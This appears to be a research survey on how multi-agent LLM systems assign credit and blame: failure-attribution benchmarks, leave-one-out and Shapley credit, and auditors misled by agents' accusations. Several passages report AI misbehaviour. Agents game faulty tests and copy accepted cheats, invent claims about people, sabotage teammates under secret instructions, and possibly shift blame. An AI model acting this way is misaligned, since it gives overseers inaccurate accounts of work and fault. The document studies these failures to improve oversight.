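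The researchers also saw agents invent facts about the people involved. In a later summary, Paliskara and colleagues list "making unsupported claims about other people" among the problem behaviours, and report that these behaviours varied considerably by model and environment. Such a claim can misplace blame even when it isn't meant as an accusation. For example, if an agent says that a colleague agreed to a change when nobody had asked them, people who dislike the change will hold that colleague responsible.

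In a group food-ordering task, a check that stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. The check lets an agent see what the others asked for, but the agent could still misreport it.

### Naming a culprit while the work goes on

Teams need to notice when a member is causing trouble, but naming that member may not solve the problem. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four GPT-5.4-mini agents cooked soup in a video game and could chat while they worked. In most runs, one agent had secret instructions to disrupt the team in one of three ways: promising one thing and doing another, taking over teammates' jobs, or leaving ingredients in inconvenient places.

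For each type of disruptive agent, a teammate eventually directed a correction at it in at least 88% of runs. Fewer runs included a message that both named the agent and described the fault: 61% with the promise-breaker, 54% with the agent that took over jobs, and 31% with the agent that misplaced ingredients. Teams clearly recovered from the promise-breaker but not from the misplaced ingredients.

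Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on combining blame with a diagnosis. The comparison can't fully establish this, because misplaced ingredients may be harder both to explain and to recover from. The experimenters had also fixed the disruptive agent's actions, so criticism couldn't change them, and the team could recover only if the other agents rearranged their own work. In 48% of the corrections aimed at the promise-breaker, the speaker said what it would do itself.

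Blame was least accurate when the agents' duties overlapped. The disruptive agent looked productive while it was taking over jobs, and its teammates at first spread the blame among themselves. It defended itself with remarks such as "Wasn't this my job too?", which shifted the discussion from who had caused the trouble to who owned the job.

The researchers also tried instructing the other agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown. This helped against misplaced ingredients, the most damaging kind of disruption. But in teams with no disruptive member, the same instruction cut the number of soups by 37.5%, because looking for a culprit takes attention away from the work.

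### Copying a cheat that earned credit

Agents can also learn from their team's shared record which work earns credit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code tailored to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by making the program return the wrong answer the test required. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

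Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their instructions left it out.

Cheating spread through the team. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To test the effect of approval, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, a model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the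 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

Approval explains part of the copying, since agents often cited it as their reason. But a cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't, even when the cheat is labelled "rejected" in the record. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might therefore work better than labelling them, though Vaid didn't test this.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models generally resist copying, because Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

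Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. With an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Much of the influence therefore seems to come from the working context, which a developer can clear.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the shared record labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. The warning's location also mattered, since a note above an honest agent's code in the shared record,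 saying that the agent had stopped work, made almost no difference to how many agents copied an accepted cheat.

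## Working out credit and fault from the record of a run

An overseer who doesn't trust the agents' reports can read the trace instead. *Failure attribution* is the task of naming the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Some traces have more than a hundred steps, so researchers mostly use language models to read them. They score the models' answers against a cause that human experts agreed on or an error that the researchers planted. In either case, someone first has to decide what counts as the cause.

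### One bug and two suspects

Suppose a coder writes a booking program at step 3 and forgets about leap years. At step 5, a tester told to check the dates tries a few ordinary ones and approves the program, which then crashes on 29 February.

Most work on the subject uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run, correct the action at step *i*, and let the rest of the run continue from there. Call the new run *τᵢ*, and let *Z* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Step *i* is a *decisive error* if

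*Z*(*τᵢ*) = 0.

Correcting the coder's step passes this test, and so does correcting the tester's, because a tester that tried 29 February would have sent the program back. When more than one step passes, the earliest counts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, so the right answer is the coder.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later agent has an explicit duty to catch a mistake, that agent is at fault for missing it, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under this rule, the tester is at fault. If the tester blames the coder for the bug, it is correct under the first rule but shifting blame under the second.

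If the program has two bugs and either is enough to crash it, correcting one changes nothing, so no step passes the test. In that case, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, which doesn't help if the bugs are equally bad. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each bug a responsibility of 1/2. The BLAME benchmark in *POIROT*, which plants faults in a clinical team and a trading team, counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the right set of agents.

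Even with a single bug, somebody must decide what the correct action would have been. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts go through 289 logs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst may think the team should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code, so they will blame different steps.

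TraceElephant's annotators had a rule about checkers, and their first independent answers agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Who&When's annotators were unsure in 15% to 30% of cases.

### What the judge gets to see

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. When Zhang and colleagues introduced it, their best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step that caused it.

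In and colleagues attribute such low scores largely to the demand for a single answer. When they sampled models several times and compared the answers with every step the experts had marked, the models found many of those steps. Part of the improvement comes from easier scoring, since more tries and a longer list of accepted answers produce more matches. Still, a short list of suspect steps, ranked by how many experts chose each, is probably more useful to a developer than one confident answer that is usually wrong.

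The scores are also low because Who&When's logs include what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they received. A subagent that followed a bad handoff may therefore appear to be at fault. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer couldn't reliably find the fault from the log in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, so they collected 220 failures with complete records, then hid parts of each record from the judge.

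| What the judge saw | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The complete record nearly doubled the judge's accuracy at identifying the step, and most of the gain came from including the agents' inputs. But the judge still missed the step in 70% of cases, even though it had the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

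Chen and colleagues also let the judge rerun the system from the steps it suspected. This raised its accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30.3% to 33.3%, but made almost no difference to its accuracy in identifying the agent at fault.

Reruns can mislead because agents don't do the same thing every time. Suppose the coder forgets leap years in half of all runs. If a judge slightly rewords the planner's good instruction at step 1 and reruns everything after it, the program will work half the time, because the coder got another try. When it does, a judge that relies on one rerun and the earliest-step rule would blame the planner. To avoid this, the judge would have to rerun from step 1 many times with and without the change, which soon takes a lot of compute.

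### Following an error through the run

A mistake often becomes visible long after it was made. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates an error's origin from its activation, the first visible deviation, the later symptoms and the final failure. In the booking program, the error originates in step 3, but nothing looks wrong until 29 February. Errors are also harder to locate in long traces. According to DCFA, earlier methods' accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from about 15% for traces of 10 steps to almost zero for traces of nearly 100.

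Several newer methods therefore have a model map which steps used information from which others. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called EMFA. The model starts where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that fed into it. It then reads forwards and notes where a mistake entered, where agents passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. A separate search looks for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model predicts which correction would have made the run succeed, without rerunning anything.

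*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also examines how each agent used what it received. In one case, a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A map of the information flow shows only that the second agent relied on the first. BLADE has a model check whether the second agent used the result faithfully and label the step as introducing, passing on or repairing an error.

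Both research groups tested their methods on Who&When without giving the judge the correct answer to the task. The table gives accuracy separately for the 58 runs by a hand-built team of agents and the 126 runs by teams assembled by a program.

| Method | Judge model | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Assembled: agent | Assembled: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
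| Read the whole trace at once | GPT-4o | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Read the whole trace at once | Jev | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

With GPT-4o, simply reading the trace was worse than guessing at the step for the assembled teams, and EMFA was far better. But the simple method did as well as EMFA on those steps once the judge was Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Much of the apparent progress since 2025 may therefore come from the judge model and the form of the question. (DCFA also reports gains on Who&When, but its judge gets the correct answer to the task, so its scores don't belong in this table.)

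EMFA also has built-in rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out, so some of its advantage could come from matching the annotators' conventions.

On the hand-built team's steps, BLADE beat the simple method by only four runs, and a method that repeatedly halves the trace did as well as BLADE. The evidence for checking how agents used information is stronger and comes from four sets of runs. Giving the judge only the dependencies between steps changed its accuracy by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points. Adding the findings about how agents had used the information raised it by another 2.4 to 3.4 points.

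A single flag, however, is weak evidence against an agent. In Who&When's natural failures, 11.9% of the decisions that BLADE flagged as introducing an error were decisive, compared with 5.2% of unflagged decisions. An overseer who treated every flag as proof of fault would usually blame the wrong step.

### Planted errors

The hand-built team in Who&When is Magentic-One. BLADE found the right step in 31.0% of that team's natural failures but in 80.9% of its runs with planted errors. The runs with planted errors come from Who&When Pro, whose creators told an agent in its prompt to make a mistake and then let the run continue. Planting an error gives researchers a known cause of failure, but it can also leave marks unrelated to the mistake. In 636 of 811 runs, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's own record of its instructions. Guo, Long and Zhang removed this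 mark from the logs before their tests.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for further marks left by planted errors in Who&When Pro. For the two systems that record the agents' reasoning, a simple word-counting program that read each step in isolation picked the planted step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, a text-game agent, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% when GPT-4.1 was used to look for the mistake itself.

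Xu and Gao then trained small judges on these runs. The judges scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. If a developer trained a judge this way and used it on real failures, it could confidently assign blame based on where the reasoning in the log stops.

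The mix of planted and natural failures can also affect which judge looks best. On the AFTraj benchmark, a word-counting program and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors. The program did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The planted and natural groups also contain different kinds of tasks, so planting may not explain the whole difference.

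The scoring method also affects how attribution methods compare. In Aegis, another benchmark, the task is to identify the set of faulty agents. Under a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But blaming every agent was exactly right in only 1.5% of runs, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

### Measuring credit by removing an agent

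A developer can measure an agent's credit for a success by rerunning the task without that agent, which gives its leave-one-out contribution. *Agent That Matters*, a 2026 conference paper, applied this idea to MetaGPT, a team whose agents play roles in a software company. On two sets of short programming problems, the Product Manager was a "veto player", meaning a team without it achieves nothing. The QA Engineer, which tests the code, made almost no difference or made the results worse.

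The Product Manager's score doesn't show that it did its job well. If the other agents can't start without a requirements document, even a mediocre Product Manager will look indispensable. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, warns that this kind of score can mix up what an agent contributes to the task with its part in keeping the system running.

One study compared removing an agent with giving it a different model or a better prompt. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, when the team had an orchestrator, removal concentrated importance on a few agents, while changing models spread it much more evenly. This makes sense if a team needs an orchestrator but can manage with various models in that role. The question of how much the orchestrator contributed therefore has at least two correct answers, depending on whether the comparison is with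 having no orchestrator or with having one that runs a different model.

A developer who wants to improve the team should measure the effect of the change they plan to make. Teams succeeded on 44.2% of tasks when Lu and colleagues used removal scores to choose which agent's prompt to improve, and on 48.0% when they chose by directly measuring the effect of better prompts.

Asking a model to predict how the team would do without an agent takes much less compute than removing the agent, but the predictions were unreliable. On the Minecraft tasks, they were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model expected a reduced team to succeed when it failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5-mini. Such predictions will tend to understate what the missing agents contributed, and their unreliability gives an overseer reason to doubt an agent's own account of how the team would have done without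 it.

Removing one agent at a time gives little or no credit to agents that can replace each other, as in Ben-Gal and Tong's example of two agents that are both right. Lu and colleagues saw this in a test based on office work, where two agents had the same role. The Shapley value gives such agents some credit because it also counts smaller teams that include only one of them. In most other cases the two methods ranked agents similarly, and removing one agent at a time used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens as the Shapley value.

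An agent's importance also depends on which result the developer measures. Lu and colleagues studied a simulated medical team by changing one agent's model at a time. Changing the Specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score on medical ethics by 0.06. Changing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. Someone who looked only at diagnoses would have credited the Specialist and hardly noticed the Safety Reviewer.

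### Letting agents negotiate their shares

Another approach is to have the agents agree on who deserves what. In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each agent considers before acting whether its plan would help or harm the others, and offers or asks for payment accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its own contribution, and the agents bargain over the final shares.

In the simplest test, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1, so that the other can escape through a door and gain 10. Without a deal, neither has a reason to pull the lever. Together they gain 9, and the Shapley value gives each 4.5, so the agent that escapes should transfer 5.5 to the other. With ordinary negotiation, the agents cooperated only some of the time. With the first half of the procedure, they cooperated, but whoever reached an agreement first often got too much. The full procedure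 brought the shares close to the Shapley values.

However, the formula for the agents' own estimates is flawed. It always uses what an agent adds to the full team, so it gives the leave-one-out contribution instead of the Shapley value. In the lever game, neither agent can gain anything alone, so each could claim the whole 9, and the bargaining would then have to settle claims totaling 18.

Hua and colleagues also tried the procedure on ChatDev, another simulated software company. They compared each role's share with a measure based on its lines of code, approved decisions, documents and bug fixes. This measure gives a range for each role because they allowed for different weights on each kind of work.

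| Role | Calculator: measured | Calculator: share | Painting app: measured | Painting app: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 7.5–17.5% | 15% | 4.3–10.0% | 5% |
| Counselor | 2.1–6.4% | 3% | 1.3–3.8% | 5% |
| Chief product officer | 5.4–14.4% | 20% | 5.9–16.3% | 20% |
| Chief technology officer | 5.0–11.7% | 25% | 8.6–20.0% | 10% |
| Programmer | 30.9–47.1% | 25% | 26.4–39.1% | 35% |
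| Reviewer | 11.1–17.9% | 12% | 15.6–25.9% | 25% |

Five of the twelve shares fall outside ranges that are already wide, although Hua and colleagues describe the match as strong. On the calculator, the chief technology officer got 25% for making two decisions, the same share as the programmer, who wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and fixed half the bugs. It is also unclear how far the agents decided these shares themselves, since Hua and colleagues at one point call the rewards "human-assigned".

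The mismatch doesn't prove that anyone claimed too much, because the measure counts decisions and lines of code regardless of whether they made the program better.

### Checkers with nothing to catch

In the painting app, the reviewer's measured contribution came almost entirely from fixing the project's two bugs. If the programmer had made no mistakes, the same careful review would have counted for less than 1%.

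Removing the checker and rerunning the task has the same problem. Suppose one team's coder produces a serious bug in 2% of runs, and its tester catches every one. Removing the tester lowers the team's success rate by 2 percentage points. Another team's coder produces a serious bug in 30% of runs, and its tester catches only half of them. Removing that tester lowers the success rate by 15 points, so the worse tester looks more than seven times as valuable. MetaGPT's QA Engineer may have scored so low partly because short programming problems gave it few bugs to catch, although a tester can also do real harm by rejecting good code or prompting bad changes.

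A developer who rewarded testers by this score would give them a reason to prefer careless coders and to report bugs that don't exist. Planting known bugs and counting how many a tester finds would measure its skill more fairly, as long as the planted bugs don't have telltale signs, as the errors in Who&When Pro do.

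## What happens when agents' own statements decide who is blamed

An investigator without a full trace has to rely on the agents' statements about a failure. An investigator with the trace may still want to question the agents, since each has information about its own part of the job. Two studies of how well this works seem to disagree. Arslan found that agents' accusations led an auditor to the wrong culprit, while *POIROT* found that a team's agents were usually better than an outside judge at identifying the source of a fault.

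### Six steps and one planted defect

Arslan simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying raw materials, manufacturing, inspecting quality, shipping, receiving goods at a distribution centre and receiving them at a shop. A separate agent handled each step and reported whether it had noticed a problem, what kind it was and which step it suspected. In half of the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document.

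The agents couldn't influence each other because the program that passed the work along added only fixed text, none of it written by an agent. If several agents named the same wrong step, they hadn't copied each other.

There were 480 basic cases. Each had 12 versions, and each version came both with and without a defect. Every one went through all six agents five times, for a total of 345,600 requests to each of the two models used as agents, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

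The 12 versions tested a prediction about diffusion of responsibility. Some prompts made each agent individually responsible for flagging problems, and others made all the agents jointly responsible. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies. Before collecting the data, Arslan publicly registered the prediction that joint responsibility would do more harm as the number of companies grew. The results didn't support it. The estimated effects for the two models were each about one percentage point, in opposite directions, and both could be due to chance.

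The wording may still have had a small effect regardless of the number of companies. In a later analysis, agents assigned individual responsibility were better at telling defective runs from clean ones, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 mini's improvement came almost entirely from the most emphatic of three wordings. When similar sentences assigned responsibility for documentation instead, individual responsibility made both models nearly 5 points worse. A developer therefore can't count on a sentence about personal responsibility to make agents more watchful.

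### Why agents seemed to protect their own company

Agents that raised an alarm nearly always named a suspected origin, so their reports could also be used to check for blame shifting. With six companies, GPT-4.1 mini's agents named the right step 6.1% of the time when the defect had started in their own company and 37.2% of the time when it had started elsewhere. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%. The agents appeared to be protecting their own companies from blame.

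However, when six companies each own one step, only the agent at the step where the defect entered can be judging its own company. That agent finds the defect in the material it receives, so it concludes that someone earlier in the pipeline was responsible. Its answer is wrong according to the experimenter's records but reasonable given what it saw.

The single-company version confirmed that ownership wasn't the cause. Its agents had no other company to blame, but the accuracy of agents one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the defect was. Splitting the chain among three companies hardly changed accuracy at matching positions. It went from 97.7% to 97.6% at one position, 16.4% to 17.3% at another and 5.4% to 1.6% at a third.

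Position matters so much partly because the agents tend to name step 1 as the source of the defect. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 mini's agents named step 1 in 95% of runs, and they usually did so even when the missing document was a "final release check". Agents with this habit will look very accurate when the defect starts at step 1 and very inaccurate when it starts anywhere else.

This analysis rules out loyalty to a company, but an agent may still be protecting its own step. An agent that believes the defect was already in the material it received will accuse an earlier step, and so will an agent that is making excuses. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to put the defect in the agent's own output and give the agent clear evidence that the material it received was sound.

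### An auditor that follows the accusations

Arslan then asked an auditor, a Qwen3-30B model that had not taken part in the work, to identify where each defect had entered. The auditor read either the agents' reports or the raw documentation of the same run. In another version, it read the reports with only the clause "Suspected origin: step *N*" deleted, leaving the alarm, the type of problem and the agent's description.

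| Team's model | Did any agent name the true origin? | Reports as filed | Reports without the clause | Raw documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4.1 mini's agents all missed the defect's true origin in 59.5% of the runs in this comparison. In those runs, the auditor was right 4.1% of the time when it read the agents' reports, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five steps. It was right 60.3% of the time with the raw documentation, so it could find the defect but followed the agents' reports instead.

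Reports differ from raw documentation in many ways, so the best evidence of what went wrong comes from deleting the clause. The deletion raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% and reduced the share of these runs in which it named one of the agents' suspects from 94.4% to 3.4%. The remaining gap between 45.2% and 60.3% suggests that the reports also left out some useful evidence.

Other explanations account for at most part of the improvement. The share of runs in which the auditor gave no answer fell from 34.8% to 26.2%, so the improvement didn't come from declining to answer more often. Repeating the test with both versions mixed in one session gave nearly the same results, so a change in the model between sessions wasn't responsible either. In nearly a third of the runs where Claude Haiku 4.5's agents had named the wrong step, an agent's description still mentioned the true step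 or the company responsible. Leaving those runs out reduced the improvement from 26.7 points to 20.1.

The clause helped the auditor when it was correct. If at least one agent had named the true origin, deleting the clause lowered the auditor's score by 14.7 points with GPT-4.1 mini's reports and 9.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. Correct suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5 led to better verdicts than the raw documentation did. But the auditor followed correct and incorrect suggestions almost equally often.

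A false alarm could also lead the auditor to accuse an innocent company. In this test, the auditor was told that there might be no defect. In runs without a defect where at least one agent raised an alarm, the auditor still named a culprit 34.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 mini's teams and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5's, though Haiku's teams raised few false alarms.

The auditor accused nobody in 7,996 clean runs where every agent had reported no problem. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor relays accusations but almost never makes its own. The evidence doesn't establish this, because accusing nobody was the right answer in all of those runs. The runs didn't test whether the auditor would catch a real defect that every agent had kept quiet about, which matters more for detecting error concealment.

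The person questioning the auditor can also mislead it by asserting that a defect exists. When the prompt did this, the auditor agreed in 62.3% of the silent clean runs from one model's teams and 83.3% of those from the other's. In GPT-4.1 mini's defective runs, where the assertion was true, the auditor's verdicts were still less accurate with it (26.0%) than with the neutral question (38.2%).

### Stronger auditors and a software pipeline

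More capable auditors also followed wrong suggestions. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using about 200 runs for each combination of auditor, team and type of suggestion. Another test used the Qwen auditor again, but on a software pipeline in which six vendors handled the steps from receiving source code to releasing the program. The table covers only runs in which no agent had named the true origin.

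| Auditor and setting | Team's model | Reports as filed | Reports without the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, supply chain | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5, supply chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, supply chain | GPT-4.1 mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, supply chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, software | GPT-4.1 mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
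| Qwen3-30B, software | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 partly resisted Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong suggestions, but it still scored 30.5 points higher without them. GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller Qwen model without the clause, so a stronger model isn't guaranteed to be a more independent auditor.

The harm from deleting correct suggestions varied widely. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, the two stronger auditors lost 30.0 and 17.5 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5's, they lost 4.5 and 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. In the software pipeline, deleting correct suggestions did no detectable harm, probably because the rest of the record had enough evidence for the auditor to find the origin without them.

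### Working out when to withhold accusations

Whether an auditor should see the agents' suspicions therefore depends on how often the agents are right. Arslan expresses the overall change in accuracy from deleting the clause as

Δ = P(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + P(correct) × Δ(correct).

Here "wrong" means that no agent named the true origin, and "correct" means that at least one did. For GPT-4.1 mini's supply-chain teams, Δ(wrong) is +41.2 points and Δ(correct) is −14.7. Suppose that the agents miss the origin in 60% of failures. Deleting the clause then changes accuracy by

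0.6 × 41.2 − 0.4 × 14.7 = +18.8 points.

If they miss it in only 10% of failures, the change is

0.1 × 41.2 − 0.9 × 14.7 = −9.1 points.

The break-even point is an error rate of about 26%, or about 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5's teams. Those teams missed the origin in 27% of runs, close to break-even, so deleting the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy (63.2% before and 63.5% after). In the software pipeline, GPT-4.1 mini's agents would have to miss the origin in less than about 3% of failures for their suspicions to be worth passing on.

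The formula fits some totals less closely. GPT-4.1 mini's teams had an error rate close to the 60% assumed above, but the auditor's overall accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 35.5%. The overall figures may include runs in which no agent named a suspect, so there was nothing to delete.

To use the formula, a developer has to measure how often the agents are right on a set of failures with known causes, and measure again after changing the team, the auditor or the kind of work. A developer who has never done this can't tell whether the agents' suspicions help.

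### Agents that investigate their own failure

*POIROT* relies more on agents' testimony. After a failed run, each agent receives the parts of the log that involve it and writes an assessment of its own and the other agents' conduct. The agents then read a summary of all the assessments, question each other by message and vote in private. A vote can name several suspects or none, and the suspects include people and equipment as well as agents. A program counts the votes.

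The researchers compared this procedure with a single judge, an outside call to the same model that read the whole log. On 121 of the Who&When failures collected by Zhang and colleagues, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the team's verdict was right in 57.9% of cases and the single judge's in 30.6%. The team's advantage was smaller with two open models. GPT-OSS 120B was right in 53.7% of cases as a team and 40.5% as a single judge, and GPT-OSS 20B in 50.4% and 36.4%.

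These comparisons favour the team because the full procedure used 10 to 14 times as many tokens. An outside judge might also have improved if it had answered several times and taken a vote.

The first version of *POIROT* compared only the full procedure with a single judge. The project's code page reports a rise from 21.3% to 50.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that doesn't show which step was responsible. In the revised version, the agents voted at four different points, both on the Who&When failures and on two teams with planted faults (a clinical team with three agents and a trading team with twelve). The table gives the share of correct verdicts for the planted faults.

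| Team and model | Single judge | Vote from own log | After private self-assessment | After sharing assessments | After questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, DeepSeek | 17.3% | 32.0% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Clinical, GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 40.7% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
| Clinical, GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 29.3% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 18.7% |
| Trading, DeepSeek | 53.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
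| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Private self-assessment followed by a vote beat the single judge in every row. Sharing the assessments hardly changed the clinical team's results but greatly reduced the trading team's accuracy, which fell by 49 points for two of the three models. Questioning recovered part of that loss for those two models but made the other four results worse.

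The researchers attribute most of the improvement to self-assessment, but its effect varies by team and model. With DeepSeek, self-assessment nearly doubled the clinical team's accuracy but added only 2 points for the trading team, where a vote based on each agent's own log had already reached 83.3%. Most of the trading team's improvement came from having twelve agents each vote on a part of the log.

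On the Who&When failures, sharing and questioning made little difference. DeepSeek's agents were right in 55.4% of cases after private self-assessment and 57.9% after the full procedure. The Who&When teams had only two to four agents, which may have made it harder for a popular suspicion to spread.

Stopping after the private vote also saves tokens. In the trading team, self-assessment and a private vote used 14 to 23 times as many tokens as the single judge, while the full procedure used 78 to 111 times as many.

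### How a shared suspicion wins the vote

The shared summary listed every agent's suspects and highlighted those that several agents had flagged. The agents mostly kept their own suspect and added the popular one, whereas an agent that conforms in a debate gives up its own answer. In the trading team, 82% of GPT-OSS 120B's votes and 36% of DeepSeek's gained a component that wasn't at fault.

Suppose the news analyst has invented a scandal. Eight of the twelve agents blame the news analyst, and three blame the fundamentals analyst, which studies company accounts. After reading the summary, all twelve blame the fundamentals analyst, and the original eight still blame the news analyst as well. The fundamentals analyst is innocent but now gets the blame by 12 votes to 8. An overseer who read a few individual votes would see the news analyst named in most of them and might not notice the problem.

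With DeepSeek, the agents blamed the fundamentals analyst in at least 16 of 17 runs for each of four faults planted elsewhere. GPT-OSS 120B's agents converged on blaming the market analyst instead. Across both models, sharing turned a right verdict into a wrong one in about half of the trading cases and corrected almost no wrong verdicts.

The researchers chose not to remove oddities in the trading data that were unrelated to the planted faults, so the agents may have agreed on something that really was strange but hadn't caused the failure. Sharing might do less harm when nothing else in the record looks suspicious. The ballot may also have contributed, because it let agents follow the group without dropping their own suspect. The researchers suggest testing an instruction to name one root cause, and a summary that doesn't list the most frequently flagged suspects.

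### Whether faulty agents name themselves

The instructions invite agents to admit fault by requiring each one to say whether it fulfilled its role and by noting that the cause of the failure may lie in its own actions. The original counting method also gave slightly more weight to a vote if the voter was among the agents it blamed, though this never changed a verdict. But *POIROT* breaks the votes down by role, not by whether the voter was at fault, so it doesn't establish how often a faulty agent blames itself.

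When the planted fault was in the doctor agent and the agents voted from their logs alone, the clinical team using GPT-OSS 120B correctly blamed the doctor in all ten runs. But across the 150 runs with this form of voting, the doctor agent never cast a fully correct vote and left 97% of its votes blank, so the verdicts against it must have come mainly from the other two agents.

The doctor agent also left its vote blank when others were at fault, so its blank votes don't show that it was protecting itself. When it wrote a self-assessment first, its blank votes fell to 43% and its fully correct votes rose to 13%. Some of those correct votes may have been admissions of fault, but they could equally have been accurate accusations of others.

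### When testimony helps

Both studies collected the agents' first statements separately, so privacy alone can't explain why one set was more useful. It also matters whether the wrong answers match. In DeepSeek's trading team, only 35% of individual votes after self-assessment were exactly right, but the combined verdict was right 85.3% of the time. If four of twelve agents name the culprit and the other eight each name someone different or nobody, the culprit still gets the most votes.

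Asking agents separately prevents them from copying each other's mistakes but doesn't remove mistakes they all tend to make. Arslan's agents never read each other's reports, but those running on GPT-4.1 mini tended to blame step 1, so counting their accusations would have repeated the error. The agents in *POIROT*'s teams also ran on a single model, but their roles and logs differed, which may have made their mistakes less alike.

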